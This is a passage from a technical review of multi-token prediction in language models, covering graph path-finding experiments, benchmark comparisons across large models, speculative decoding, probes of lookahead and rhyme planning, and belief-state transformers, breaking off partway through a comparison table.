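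Suppose a training path to D runs A, X, C, D, and the graph also has an edge from B to C. At A, the second-step target is C. The model can make C more likely by raising the score of any node with an edge to C, including B. Raising B's score increases the weight for "B leads to D", which is correct even though no training path to D went through B. It also increases the weight for "A has an edge to B", which may be false.

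Zhong and colleagues found both effects in the weights. When they fixed the extra matrix to the true edges, the average weight was 0.63 for connections the model had seen in training and 0.34 for those it could only infer through the second-step loss, while everything else was near zero. False edges averaged 0.16, compared with 1.90 for true ones. Better path-finding can therefore come with small errors in the model's map of the graph. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) raises the same concern more broadly, that a model can perform better while still relying on shortcuts that break the rules of its environment.

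The table shows the percentage accuracy of a one-layer transformer on random 100-node graphs. Each column gives the number of steps from the start to the nearest node that appeared in the training data on a path to the target, so the problems get harder from left to right.

| Training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more | All test paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 | 89.3 |
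| Two tokens, parallel heads | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 | 88.7 |
| Three tokens, parallel heads | 90.8 | 83.4 | 62.2 | 34.6 | 86.9 |
| Two tokens, sequential module | 93.7 | 88.8 | 67.8 | 31.9 | 90.9 |

Parallel heads helped on the hardest problems and hurt slightly on the easy ones, which are much more common, so overall accuracy fell. On Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, two parallel heads did worse than next-token training at all five training set sizes, and the sequential module did better. The sequential module barely helped on the hardest graph problems. Receiving the true next node can't be the only reason, because Zhong and colleagues' variant also adds the true next node to the hidden state before the second prediction, and it reached 39.3% on those problems.

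Some of the harm from two-token training comes from limited capacity. On graphs with 300 nodes, a model that represented each node with 120 numbers scored 56.2% on problems two steps away after next-token training, but only 50.1% after two-token training. With 320 numbers per node, two-token training scored higher, at 57.5% against 55.9%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the two predictions conflict when the model has too little room for both. This cross-token trade-off is larger than the one in ordinary pretraining because the loss scores the later token directly at the earlier position.

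## Does multi-token prediction improve large language models, or mainly speed them up?

The studies that best explain how multi-token prediction works used small models and puzzles. Developers of large models have also adopted the method, because it often raises scores on code and mathematics by a few points and the extra heads can make generation two or three times as fast. The speedup is well established, but the gain in quality is smaller and less consistent, and it is weak evidence that the models look further ahead.

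### Better code from larger models

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, on at least 91 billion tokens of code. They tested them on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. The smallest models did worse with the multi-token loss than with next-token training, and the larger ones did better. At 13 billion parameters, the multi-token model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers overlooked the loss because it helps only at scale.

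They also varied the number of predicted tokens, training 7-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt. APPS is a harder set of programming problems, and the results here are for its introductory level.

| Tokens predicted | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
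| 6 | 31.9 | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 3.5 |

Predicting four tokens at a time worked best on the first two tests, but the advantage narrowed with more training. After training on a trillion tokens, in four passes over the data, the four-token model led the next-token model by 2.4 points on MBPP, tied it on HumanEval and trailed it by 1.1 points on APPS.

The largest improvement came from models that read raw bytes instead of tokens. Predicting eight bytes at once raised the MBPP score from 19.3% to 32.3%.

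Results on ordinary language were mixed. On six standard tests, mostly multiple-choice, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict two tokens did as well as the next-token model, and a four-token model did slightly worse. Both wrote better summaries than the next-token model, though their lead shrank as the training data grew from 200 to 500 billion tokens. On GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, the two-token model clearly beat the next-token model after 200 billion tokens but did worse than it after 500 billion.

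### DeepSeek-V3 and later comparisons

DeepSeek trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 with one extra module, so each position predicted two tokens. It multiplied the extra loss by 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and by 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the main purpose was to improve the model itself, but the module can also speed up generation after training.

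To measure the effect, DeepSeek trained each of two smaller models both with and without the module, and removed it before testing. The Chinese company MiniMax published a similar comparison in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), as did the chip maker NVIDIA in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). All four models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, from adding multi-token prediction. MATH contains competition problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions.

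| | DeepSeek, small | DeepSeek, large | MiniMax | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in use per token | 2.4 billion | 20.9 billion | 2 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.33 trillion | 540 billion | 500 billion | 1 trillion |
| HumanEval | +6.1 | +9.2 | +0.4 | – |
| MBPP | +1.0 | +0.6 | – | +1.3 |
| GSM8K | +6.0 | +1.7 | – | +2.0 |
| MATH | +1.9 | +1.2 | +1.7 | – |
| MMLU | +3.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +1.2 |

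Most of the changes are positive, but few are large. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 9.2-point gain represents 15 more correct programs. The same model gained just 0.6 points on MBPP. NVIDIA reports an average improvement of 2.4% relative to the original scores, or about 1.6 percentage points.

The effect on next-token prediction also varied. DeepSeek found almost no change in how well its models predicted a standard collection of text, while NVIDIA reported a lower validation loss. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports clear benchmark gains in a 14-billion-parameter model whose validation loss hardly changed.

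These comparisons hold the amount of text constant, but the extra module adds computation. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's comparison leaves out the added training time. For Mellum2, the added time was 7%. A next-token model given the same extra time might close some of the gap. Gloeckle and colleagues' comparison is fairer in this respect because they kept the total number of layers the same.

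### Drafting tokens

The main use of the extra heads after training is speculative decoding. Normally, a model has to run once for every token it generates. In speculative decoding, a faster drafter, such as the extra heads, predicts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in a single run. It keeps the predictions that come before the first one it rejects, then generates the next token itself. Checking several tokens takes little longer than generating one, unless the hardware is already busy with many requests. With a suitable acceptance rule, the output has exactly the same probabilities as in ordinary generation, so drafting changes only the speed.

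DeepSeek-V3 accepts 85–90% of the extra tokens its multi-token prediction module predicts, and so generates 1.8 times as many tokens per second. Gloeckle and colleagues' model, which predicts four tokens at once, accepted an average of 2.5 of its 3 extra tokens on code and ran three times as fast.

A high acceptance rate doesn't show that the main model had computed the later token in advance. DeepSeek's module receives the token the main model has just generated before it predicts the next one, and many tokens are easy to predict at that point.

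### From quality to speed

DeepSeek's design spread quickly. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo, GLM, Meituan's LongCat and Qwen3-Next among the models that use it, and Teoh adds DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

Developers credit multi-token prediction with different benefits, and their emphasis has moved towards speed. MiniMax credits it with both better scores and faster generation. It trained M2 with one prediction module and the same loss weights as DeepSeek-V3, then expanded to three late in pretraining so the model could draft more tokens. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) has a chapter on the speed-up.

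NVIDIA's reports show the shift most clearly. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* claims "modest improvements in model quality" as well as faster generation, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also claims both. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a training stage, added for the next model, that makes the extra head a better drafter by training it to match the main model's predictions instead of the real text. By October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) was presenting the head as support for speculative decoding.

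*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network, which DeepSeek pretrained without multi-token prediction before training a separate drafter, DSpark. The pretrained model performs about as well as the pretrained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the parameters. A strong model can evidently be pretrained without multi-token prediction, but this doesn't show that multi-token prediction was useless, because DeepSeek also changed the architecture and the data.

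*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) keeps Xiaomi's term "multi-token prediction module" but uses it for a different method. The module is now a five-layer drafter that fills in seven tokens at once, using a design developed for speculative decoding.

A separate drafter can also speed up generation more than the built-in heads do. In *HyperDFlash* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash's built-in module made generation 2.25 times as fast on average, and a new separate drafter made it 2.80 times as fast. When the built-in module drafted six tokens instead of three, the average accepted length rose only from 2.93 to 3.08, and the extra drafting cut the speed-up to 1.76 times. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash was trained with multi-token prediction, which may have made its hidden states easier to draft from. Teoh notes that it remains open how well separate drafters work on models without that training.

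### The cost to next-token prediction

Teoh's *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* attributes part of the method's inconsistent results to the usual training recipe. An extra head is trained on the error $p-x$, which splits into $p-q$ and $q-x$, where $p$ is the extra head's prediction, $q$ is the model's later next-token prediction for the same position, and $x$ is the actual token.

Suppose the extra head gives "house" a probability of $p = 0.3$, and the next-token head later gives it $q = 0.6$. The extra head's error on "house" is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 if the text continues with "house", which pushes the probability up, and +0.3 if it continues with "garden", which pushes it down. In both cases, part of the error is the difference $p-q = -0.3$, which moves the extra head towards the better-informed prediction, and the rest depends on which word appeared.

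In Teoh's models, this second part made up about 80% of the multi-token gradient reaching the trunk, and its signal-to-noise ratio was about a quarter of the first part's. A small step along the second part worsened next-token prediction, while a step along the first part improved it.

Teoh calls the method without this second part Soft-MTP. Training already computes $q-x$ for the next-token loss, so subtracting it from the extra head's gradient takes a one-line code change and almost no extra compute. The shared output layer still learns from the actual tokens.

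Teoh trained models of four sizes with three extra heads on 31.5 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 1.2 billion parameters. Lower perplexity is better, and the other rows are percentages. The last four rows show results after further training on mathematics or code with only the next-token loss.

| | Next token | Standard multi-token | Soft-MTP |
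|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average accuracy on eight tests | 56.75 | 56.80 | 57.31 |
| GSM8K | 47.69 | 48.60 | 49.66 |
| MATH-500 | 24.80 | 23.20 | 25.00 |
| HumanEval, 64 attempts | 39.02 | 40.85 | 43.90 |
| MBPP, 64 attempts | 58.80 | 59.80 | 61.00 |

Soft-MTP did better than standard multi-token training in every comparison and made speculative decoding slightly faster. But plain next-token training had the lowest perplexity on the web text. The three extra heads also added about 26% more arithmetic per training token, so a next-token model with the same compute budget could have trained on about a quarter more text.

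The perplexities at all four sizes show that standard multi-token training raises next-token loss less in larger models, and that Teoh's remedy, Soft-MTP, removes more of that increase as models grow. The increase was 0.048 in the smallest model, with 167 million parameters, and 0.030 in the largest. Soft-MTP removed almost none of it in the smallest model and nearly half in the largest. Limited capacity may explain the increase that remains, as it seemed to in Zhong and colleagues' graph experiments.

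Multi-token prediction probably harms next-token prediction less in commercial models. Teoh gave the extra loss a weight of 1.0 and found that lowering the weight improved next-token prediction. DeepSeek-V3 used a weight of 0.3, then 0.1.

Other researchers have seen similar interference. MiniMax reports that adding modules with random weights temporarily made the main model worse, so it copied the main model's weights into them instead. In *AdaMTP*, Cui, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 10,000 examples. Adding standard multi-token prediction lowered the average score on eight tests by 0.4 to 1.3 points compared with next-token fine-tuning.

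Cui and colleagues then dropped most of the predictions that crossed a sudden rise in uncertainty, such as the start of a new idea, and average scores rose to 0.3–0.5 points above next-token fine-tuning. This result fits poorly with Gloeckle and colleagues' theory that the loss helps by giving more weight to choices that determine later text. On that theory, predictions across a hard choice are the most valuable, yet these models did better with fewer of them. The theory could still hold for pretraining, which is very different from fine-tuning on 10,000 examples.

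### Do higher scores show longer lookahead?

NVIDIA says multi-token prediction improves its model's ability to anticipate several steps. Better scores on code and mathematics are compatible with this, since both often require knowing what comes later, but they don't establish it, because changes that have nothing to do with later tokens can raise the same scores. When MiniMax split its model's experts into a larger number of smaller ones, the MATH score rose by 4.5 points and HumanEval by 2.8. Adding multi-token prediction to the same baseline raised them by 1.7 and 0.4.

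A richer training signal could explain much of the improvement. Each position supplies several targets instead of one, so the model may learn useful features from less text. That would fit Gloeckle and colleagues' finding that the gains shrank, and sometimes reversed, as training continued. It would also fit their result on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, where the best model was pretrained with four-token prediction and then fine-tuned on next-token prediction alone. The extra loss might also act as a regulariser, making the model less likely to fit accidental local patterns. None of the comparisons in large models separates these explanations from longer lookahead.

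NVIDIA's gains on multiple-choice tests also suggest a general improvement, because most of those tests don't require the model to plan a long answer. An unchanged next-token loss, as in DeepSeek's models, is inconclusive, because lookahead might help only at a few important tokens and so barely change the average over all tokens.

Multi-token prediction looks only a short distance ahead. Gloeckle and colleagues' best models predicted four tokens at a time, or eight bytes (about three tokens) for byte-level models, while a program's overall structure can depend on decisions hundreds of tokens apart. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that the method mostly captures short-range dependencies, and they propose predicting a summary of the future text instead.

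The best evidence that multi-token prediction changes lookahead in large models comes from comparing ways to train the extra heads or modules that predict later tokens. Gloeckle and colleagues found that extra heads were much more accurate when the whole model was pretrained with them than when they were added to a finished next-token model. MiniMax found that its modules ended up worse when it trained them with the main model frozen. Joint training therefore seems to put more information about the next few tokens into the main model's hidden states, whether or not that information improves its answers.

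## Can ordinary language models already predict several tokens ahead?

Ordinary next-token training also puts some information about later tokens into a model's hidden states. Models trained without any multi-token loss can select a rhyme word before generating the line, and a finished model needs fairly little extra training to output several tokens at once. This evidence suggests that, for short, predictable stretches of text, the new objectives only bring out abilities a model already has. The experiments that adapted finished models to output several tokens have not tested this on text that requires search.

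### Reading later tokens from one hidden state

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests whether more than the next token can be recovered from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an ordinary next-token model. For example, the model predicts "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in", and the paper asks whether the hidden state at "in" also contains "York".

Their best method copied that hidden state into a second run of the same model, at the end of an unrelated prompt. The prompt was a string of ten artificial tokens, which they trained to extract as much information about later tokens as possible while keeping the model frozen. With hidden states from the middle layers, the second run matched GPT-J's prediction for the token after next just over 48% of the time. A baseline built from counts of token pairs reached 20.1%.

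The test was easier than it sounds because the second run read "New" before it had to predict "York". Simple linear readouts, which had only the hidden state, did much worse. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The method worked best where the text was easiest to predict, with accuracy rising from 26% when the model's confidence in its next token was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%.

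Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear readouts to predict upcoming tokens in three large models' continuations of ordinary text. Accuracy fell with each additional token ahead, and at eight tokens ahead the readouts did no better than guessing from how common each token is. The readouts were trained on only 1,000 passages, so a better readout might be more accurate.

Hanna and Ameisen argue that reading out a later token from a model is not enough to show that it plans. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a readout could predict many later tokens even though the task needs no plan. Their first condition for planning, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. Their second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write a suitable lead-up. In "The capital of Texas is Austin",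 a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning only, because the lead-up word "is" would be the same for any capital.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found both kinds of planning in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

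When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. When they injected an unrelated word such as "green", the model wrote a line that ended in it 70% of the time across 25 poems. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

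Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through more than pretraining, and outsiders cannot inspect it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base versions that had not yet had instruction tuning. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged the hidden states at the end of many lines with each rhyme and computed

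$$s = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{-ight}} - \bar h_{\text{-ing}}).$$

They then added the vector $s$ to the hidden state of a single token at the end of the first line. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With $s$ added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. With no rhyme left to match, only the rest of the second line could make an "-ight" word more likely. Every model picked a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under the altered rhyme did about as well as normal ones. The effects were stronger in larger models and after instruction tuning, but base models showed them too, so next-token pretraining is enough to produce some planning.

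### How planning varies with size

Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in couplets by Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Near the end of the second line, these models retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did.

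The two studies may disagree partly because they used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept altering the rhyme features while the model chose the last word, so the model had the rhyme information regardless of the lead-up. Maar and colleagues removed that help, which makes a small contribution from the lead-up easier to detect. Hanna and Ameisen did find a few features in the larger models that prepared for short phrases, such as one for "night" that was active before "in the night".

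They suggest that backward planning appears late because it is hard to learn, and a model can first reduce its loss in simpler ways. Teacher forcing may also weaken the training signal for planning, because the training text supplies "an" even when the model has not planned for "accountant".

Ma and Rui compared models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, linear readouts at the line break recovered more information about the coming rhyme from larger models. Ma and Rui tested whether the models used this information by replacing the hidden state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of outputs. In every other model, the replacement had almost no effect, because the model kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

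A readout can therefore find information about later text that the model doesn't use at that position. Even the Gemma result shows only where the model stores the rhyme, since Ma and Rui did not test whether the stored rhyme affected the words leading up to it.

### What a model can work out in several runs

A next-token model can also predict the token after next without having it in any hidden state. Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, did this by adding up the possibilities for the token in between:

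$$p(x_{t+2}\mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{y} p(y\mid x_{\le t})\;p(x_{t+2}\mid x_{\le t},\,y).$$

In the earlier example, the model gives "San" a probability of 0.5 after "The flight landed in", then gives "Francisco" a probability of 1 after "San", so the probability that "Francisco" comes two tokens ahead is 0.5. Calculating this takes a separate run for every plausible next token, and each run only has to predict the token that follows.

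Mehra and colleagues then tried to get the same prediction in one run. They copied the last layer of a next-token model to make a second head, froze the rest of the network, and trained the head on 200,000 German sentences with English translations. They also tried training the head and the network together. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct token was among the top five predictions for the token after next.

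| Parameters | Head on frozen network | Best joint training | Adding up the possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 50.0 | 59.0 | 68.2 |
| 1 billion | 59.0 | 62.3 | 73.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 57.3 | 64.2 | 76.0 |
| 2.8 billion | 60.7 | 66.7 | 77.7 |

The frozen network's hidden states evidently contain a lot of information that helps predict the token after next, but less than the model can work out by reading each possible next token. Part of the gap arises because the model in the last column was fine-tuned on translation and the frozen network was not. Mehra and colleagues attribute the rest to specialisation in next-token prediction. In the larger models, the middle layers had already come close to the final next-token prediction, and Mehra and colleagues think the network had probably discarded information about later tokens by then.

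Joint training helped at every size, so at least some of what a converted model knows about later tokens can come from the conversion.

### Converting a finished model

At Apple, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Knows the Future*, converted Tulu3-8B, a fine-tuned model from the Llama 3 family, to predict eight extra tokens at once. They appended eight mask tokens to the text and trained the model to fill each one with the token that belonged there. The original weights $W$ stayed frozen. Beside them, they added small trainable matrices $A$ and $B$ that work only at the masks:

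$$y_t = W x_t + I(t)\,A B\,x_t,$$

where $I(t)$ is 1 at a mask and 0 everywhere else. The model's ordinary next-token predictions therefore stay exactly the same. A small extra network, the sampler, chooses each token in light of the one before it, which helps to avoid combinations like "San Angeles". Training took 50,000 steps on eight GPUs, with one example per GPU at each step.

Samragh and colleagues measured accuracy by having the model check its own guesses, as in speculative decoding, and counting how many tokens it produced per run. The minimum is one, since the ordinary next token always counts.

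| Masks | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Factual questions (PopQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.86 | 1.61 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 2.58 | 2.63 | 1.97 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.87 | 2.31 | 1.85 |
| 8 | 5.22 | 5.35 | 2.52 | 1.91 |

The amount each mask adds is roughly the share of runs in which every guess up to that distance was right. On school mathematics, the first mask adds 0.84 and the eighth adds 0.27. On factual questions, the first adds 0.48, the fourth adds 0.05 and the eighth adds nothing.

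*Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* changes the whole model. It starts with two copies of a trained model and freezes one as the teacher. The other copy, the student, generates a block of tokens in one forward pass. The teacher then processes the block and gives its own most likely token at each position, and training moves the student towards those tokens. For example, if the student generates "San Angeles", the teacher predicts "Francisco" after "San". The student thus learns to stick to one continuation, which also makes its output more predictable.

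Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on school mathematics problems took about 100,000 steps and 500 million target tokens, or roughly a day to a day and a half on four GPUs. The model scored 69.5% on GSM8K before the conversion. Afterwards it scored 66.0% when it wrote one token at a time, 60.7% with two, 53.0% with three, 49.8% with four and 41.5% with five.

Accuracy fell less when the program kept only tokens the model predicted with at least 90% confidence. It then averaged 3.3 tokens per run and scored 64.1%. The speed-up was smaller on open-ended tasks such as summarising news.

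### What cheap conversion shows

Samragh and colleagues conclude that the original model already contained substantial knowledge about future tokens. Their best evidence is that the method gave a reasonable speed-up with $A$ and $B$ reduced to rank 1, even without the sampler. For a $d \times d$ matrix, that leaves only $2d$ trainable numbers alongside the $d^2$ frozen ones, which seems too few to teach a model much about mathematics or code.

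*Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) uses no additional training. The frozen model drafts several tokens using masks that start as the average of the prompt's token embeddings. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the drafts the model accepted tended to have hidden states in the later layers that resembled those the true tokens would have produced. At least some of the ability to predict several tokens ahead must therefore come from ordinary training.

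But a model can have the knowledge to predict later tokens in its weights without computing those tokens in advance. Each mask passes through every layer and can attend to all the text before it, so the model does new computation there. A converted model may work out the fifth token at the fifth mask, even though the original model would never have computed it before writing the first. Pal and colleagues' linear readouts and Mehra and colleagues' frozen network are better evidence of what the model had already computed, though Mehra and colleagues' head is a full transformer layer and can do some of the computation itself. Even so, information about later tokens may be a by-product of predicting the next one, as with Wu and colleagues' breadcrumbs.

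The self-distilled model went through its set of mathematics problems about 35 times during retraining, with every weight free to change, so its success is weak evidence that the original model could already predict several tokens ahead. The same doubt applies to DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model converted from Google's Gemma 4.

The other difficulty is that some text is predictable, so a model can be confident about its next five tokens without knowing how to reach the answer. Once a solution reads "3 boxes of 12 pencils, so 3 × 12 =", the next few tokens follow from one multiplication and some stock phrasing. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, the self-distilled Llama model wrote 5.5 tokens per run at the 90% threshold, more than on GSM8K, but solved none of the problems.

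*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used readouts trained to predict a model's final answer from its hidden states before it wrote out its reasoning. On tasks that take several explicit steps, such as parity problems, the readouts performed close to chance. On tasks that depend more on meaning, the hidden states sometimes contained the gist of the answer.

A better test would apply the same conversion to a frozen network, on text whose later tokens require search. Mehra and colleagues came closest, but they tested translation, where the German sentence reveals much of what comes next. The path-star task would be more suitable. *The Depth Ceiling* prefers it to puzzles such as Blocksworld, where shallow heuristics can do fairly well.

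In the earlier example graph, the model has to write 12, 25, 66, 18. An experimenter could freeze a next-token model and train a linear readout to predict 66 from the hidden state the model uses to predict 25. The readout uses no masks and is too simple to search the graph itself. If it succeeds on new graphs, the frozen model had already computed more of the path than the next node. If it fails but adding masks to the same frozen model makes it find 66, the search probably happened in the extra computation at the masks.

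Such graphs also let an experimenter vary difficulty without changing distance. Adding nodes between 66 and the goal makes 66 take more lookups to find but leaves it two tokens ahead. The experimenter could run the same readout on two models that differ only in their pretraining loss, one trained to predict the next token and the other to predict several. If the multi-token loss only exposes lookahead that next-token training already produces, the readout should work equally well on both models, however many lookups the graph requires.

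## What is gained by predicting a summary or internal state of the future?

Heads that predict exact tokens cover only the next few tokens, and much of what they are trained to predict is unpredictable detail. Some researchers instead train models to predict a summary of the later text, or the model's own later hidden states. This has improved lookahead on puzzles, sometimes with very little extra computation. On ordinary text the gains are smaller, and it is hard to tell whether they come from lookahead.

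### Belief states

Much of this work aims to give models a belief state, a compact summary of the text so far that holds everything needed to predict the rest. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, give a formal definition. A vector $v$ is a belief state for the prefix $x_1,\ldots,x_t$ if some randomised function $g$ can use it to draw continuations with the right probabilities:

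$$g(v) \sim P(x_{t+1},\ldots,x_T \mid x_1,\ldots,x_t).$$

The function receives only $v$, not the text itself.

A model can predict every next token perfectly without having a belief state in the vector that feeds its output head. Hu and colleagues show this with a language that has two equally likely texts, ACA and BCB:

| Text so far | Vector | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | (−1, −1) | A or B, equally likely |
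| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| AC | (1, −1) | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B |

No model could predict these texts better. But the vector after A is the same as the vector after B, so it doesn't determine the last letter. The model still predicts that letter correctly, because attention gives it access to the first letter when it makes the prediction.

A similar example applies to multi-token prediction with parallel heads. Suppose the possible texts are DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, all equally likely. The last two letters match after D and differ after S, so a belief state has to record the first letter. But in both cases, each of the last two letters is A half the time. Because the heads predict each letter separately, they can do as well as possible from a vector that doesn't record the first letter.

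These theorems show that next-token and multi-token training allow a model to lack a belief state in that vector, but not that training produces such a model. Even if that vector lacks a belief state, the information may be elsewhere in the network. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary transformers represent belief states less compactly.

A network can also have a belief state without looking ahead, because the definition doesn't limit how much work $g$ may do. A copy of a path-star prompt would qualify as a belief state, since it determines the path, even if the network hasn't computed that path. A belief state therefore implies lookahead only if the part of the network that reads it is too simple to do the search itself.

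### Reading the text from both ends

The Belief State Transformer has two encoders. The forward encoder $F$ reads a prefix from left to right, and the backward encoder $B$ reads a suffix from the end of the text towards the middle. Two output heads receive both vectors. One predicts the token just after the prefix and the other predicts the token just before the suffix. If the prefix ends at position $t$ and the suffix starts at $t+k$, the loss is

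$$-\log p_{\text{next}}\big(x_{t+1}\mid F(x_{1:t}),\,B(x_{t+k:T})\big)\;-\;\log p_{\text{prev}}\big(x_{t+k-1}\mid F(x_{1:t}),\,B(x_{t+k:T})\big).$$

The original version trains on every prefix and suffix with at least one token between them.

In the earlier path-star example, the path is 12, 25, 66, 18. When the prefix ends at 12 and the suffix is 18, the heads have to predict 25 and 66. The backward encoder's input doesn't include the edges, and the heads have no direct access to the prompt, so the forward vector must encode that 66 comes before 18. This trains the model on the short backward searches that it can skip when it uses the Clever Hans cheat.

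Hu and colleagues proved that, if both heads are perfect, the forward vector is a belief state. Their proof works by generating the rest of the text backwards. With an empty suffix, the previous-token head gives the last token. The backward encoder reads that token, the head gives the one before it, and so on until the text reaches the prefix. All the information this procedure uses about the prefix comes from the forward vector. In the language of ACA and BCB, the head has to predict a final A after A and a final B after B, so the forward vectors for A and B must differ.

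After training, the Belief State Transformer can generate from left to right with an empty suffix. Hu and colleagues trained it on 8 million examples of each of three kinds of path-star graph and tested it this way. It solved all three, which had 2 arms and 5 nodes per path, 5 arms and 5 nodes, and 2 arms and 20 nodes. Models trained on next-token prediction stayed at chance, and models trained with the teacherless objective solved only the smallest graphs. Removing either the backward encoder or the previous-token loss reduced the Belief State Transformer to guessing.

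Small readout networks trained on the smallest graphs could predict every later node from the first hidden state, which was not true for the next-token model. Nodes near the end of the path became readable earliest in training. These results are good evidence of lookahead, because the readouts used a hidden state from before the path began.

Hu and colleagues also prove a theorem about why next-token training fails here. Once a model has learned the cheat perfectly, learning the first node is at least as hard as learning parity, which means telling whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones. For example, if two arms run side by side and each bit decides whether they cross at that step, the correct first node depends on whether the number of crossings is even. Gradient-based training struggles with parity because a rule that uses all but one of the bits does no better than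 chance.

The theorem supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that training doesn't reward partial progress. But it assumes that only the first node is left to learn from, which isn't true when the loss also covers the edge list, as it does in Trainin and colleagues' experiments.

### Filling in stories

Hu and colleagues tested the Belief State Transformer on text using TinyStories, a set of 2.7 million simple synthetic stories. It received the first 50 and last 100 tokens of a story and wrote the middle. They compared it with an ordinary transformer trained to fill in the middle, which reads the suffix and then the prefix before writing the missing part. The models had 80 and 85 million parameters and similar training time. GPT-4 chose the Belief State Transformer's stories 64% of the time (confidence interval 54% to 74%).

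Some of that preference may come from the search method. The Belief State Transformer branched wherever an alternative token was nearly as likely as the best one, while the other model used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of likely partial texts. When the Belief State Transformer used beam search too, its stories became more repetitive and its win rate fell.

Training the Belief State Transformer takes a lot of compute because a text of 256 tokens has about 32,000 pairs of prefix and suffix. On one GPU, the original version completed 0.2 training steps per second, against 3.1 for an ordinary transformer, and its next-token loss was higher (1.013 against 0.929). An improved version shares one set of weights between the encoders, samples 2% of the pairs and puts 90% of the loss weight on ordinary next-token prediction. It reached a loss of 0.926 at 0.8 steps per second, about a quarter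 of the ordinary model's speed.

### Four other targets

Four later methods change what the model predicts:

- **Next-Latent Prediction**, from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trains a model to predict its next hidden state from the current one and the true next token.
- **Future Summary Prediction**, from Mahajan and colleagues, uses one extra head to predict a summary of a long stretch of later text.
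- **Latent Lookahead**, from Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, feeds hidden states back into the model as extra input and trains them to predict the coming tokens.
- **LightMTP**, from Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, trains a model to predict its own hidden states several tokens later, without seeing the tokens in between.

Their costs differ a lot:

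| Method | Largest language model tested | Extra training cost | Extra work when generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-Latent Prediction | 1.3 billion parameters | almost none for one step ahead, about 11% more time for two | none |
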